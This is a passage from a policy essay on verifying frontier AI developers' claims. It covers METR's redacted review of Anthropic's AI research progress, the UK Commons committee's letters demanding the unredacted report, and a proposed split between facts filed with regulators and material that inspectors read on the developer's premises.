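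The redaction of the algorithmic progress estimates is a particular loss because regulators need figures like these to decide how often to lower a compute threshold. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to make faster progress. Both points are probably correct. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

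Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier METR review, even though it could have vetoed publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report. That review was much lighter, and it concerned whether models might act against people's intentions more than how Anthropic makes them capable. Evidence about misalignment may be easier to publish.

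Some of the arrangement's weaknesses came from its being voluntary. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. A regulator with legal powers would not depend on goodwill, but it would still face conflicts of interest among its staff. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and received an offer. The person declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the work.

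In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, objects more generally to relying on confidential readers. She argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers can't develop such standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. This objection matters less for a narrow question, such as whether the training code contains a certain technique, because two competent inspectors should give the same answer. The cause of an acceleration is much harder to establish, and METR's conclusion would be more reliable if its critics could examine the same evidence.

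### The UK committee's request

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the complete report. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, reports that the letter gave the company until 4 December to supply it or justify each redaction.

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter that Parliament has published, says that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the full report or the omitted information. White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, gave the same reason as before: the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes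 it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The letter does not address each redaction individually.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a copy on a confidential basis by 11 December. Byrne accepts that there is a case for keeping the material from the public, but argues that this does not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence.

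Byrne has the stronger argument on this point, because White's reason concerns competitors and a parliamentary committee is not one. But a copy in Westminster would be one more that someone could steal or leak, and parliamentary offices are unlikely to have the security RAND recommends for the most valuable methods. The committee could avoid this problem by sending a few members and a technical adviser to read the report at Anthropic's London office and leave without a copy. They could also question METR's staff there. Neither of the 4 December letters mentions this option.

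### Filing some facts and inspecting the rest

A regulator could apply the same idea to declarations in general. Developers would file the facts that are useful to officials and not very useful to thieves, and keep everything else on their own premises for inspectors to read. For Larch, the division might look like this:

| Information about Larch | Where it stays | How officials check it |
|---|---|---|
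| Total and active parameters, context length, training tokens, training compute, any teacher model | Regulator's files | Compare with chips and running time |
| Published techniques by name; whether the model reasons in hidden states | Regulator's files | Inspectors confirm against the code |
| Approximate compute multiplier, with its baseline and scale | Regulator's files, as a range | Inspectors see the trial results |
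| Unpublished techniques, design choices with reasons, training code | Developer's premises, with only fingerprints on file | Inspectors read it, and sample re-runs or secure hardware link it to the model |

A thief who broke into the regulator would learn that Larch's methods are, say, between one and two times as efficient as published ones, but not that the gain comes from a finer division of experts, because only the developer would keep that detail. Officials would still know enough to decide which developers to visit. For an exempted run, such as that of the invented medical model Willow, inspectors would read the code and take its fingerprint before training began. They could then use secure hardware to watch for changes.

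Fingerprints and locked computers can't stop inspectors from remembering the secrets they see. Assigning each inspector to one company would limit the damage, but then nobody could compare methods across companies, which is also the drawback of RAND's compartments.

Leaving the material with the developer also creates a risk of losing access to it. A company might go bankrupt, delete old trial results to save money, or come under a government that no longer admits inspectors. A fingerprint would show that a record was missing or altered but could not restore it. The law would have to specify how long developers must keep the sealed material. An international agreement might also need a second copy under the joint control of several countries, which would bring back some of the original danger.

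Developers would also have some influence over which facts count as sensitive. A company could call an ordinary technique a trade secret to keep it out of the regulator's files, or split an important new method into several changes that look too routine for an inspector to ask about. Inspectors would need the right to examine more of the code than the developer had marked for them.

Mathematical proofs have a stricter version of this limitation, because they cover only the question officials asked. Suppose the rule requires Larch's developer to prove that pretraining took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer could do so truthfully even if most of Larch's dangerous abilities came from distillation. An inspector reading the code might notice the distillation without looking for it. A proof would reveal it only if officials had thought to ask about it, and the methods they most need to know about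 are the ones nobody has published.
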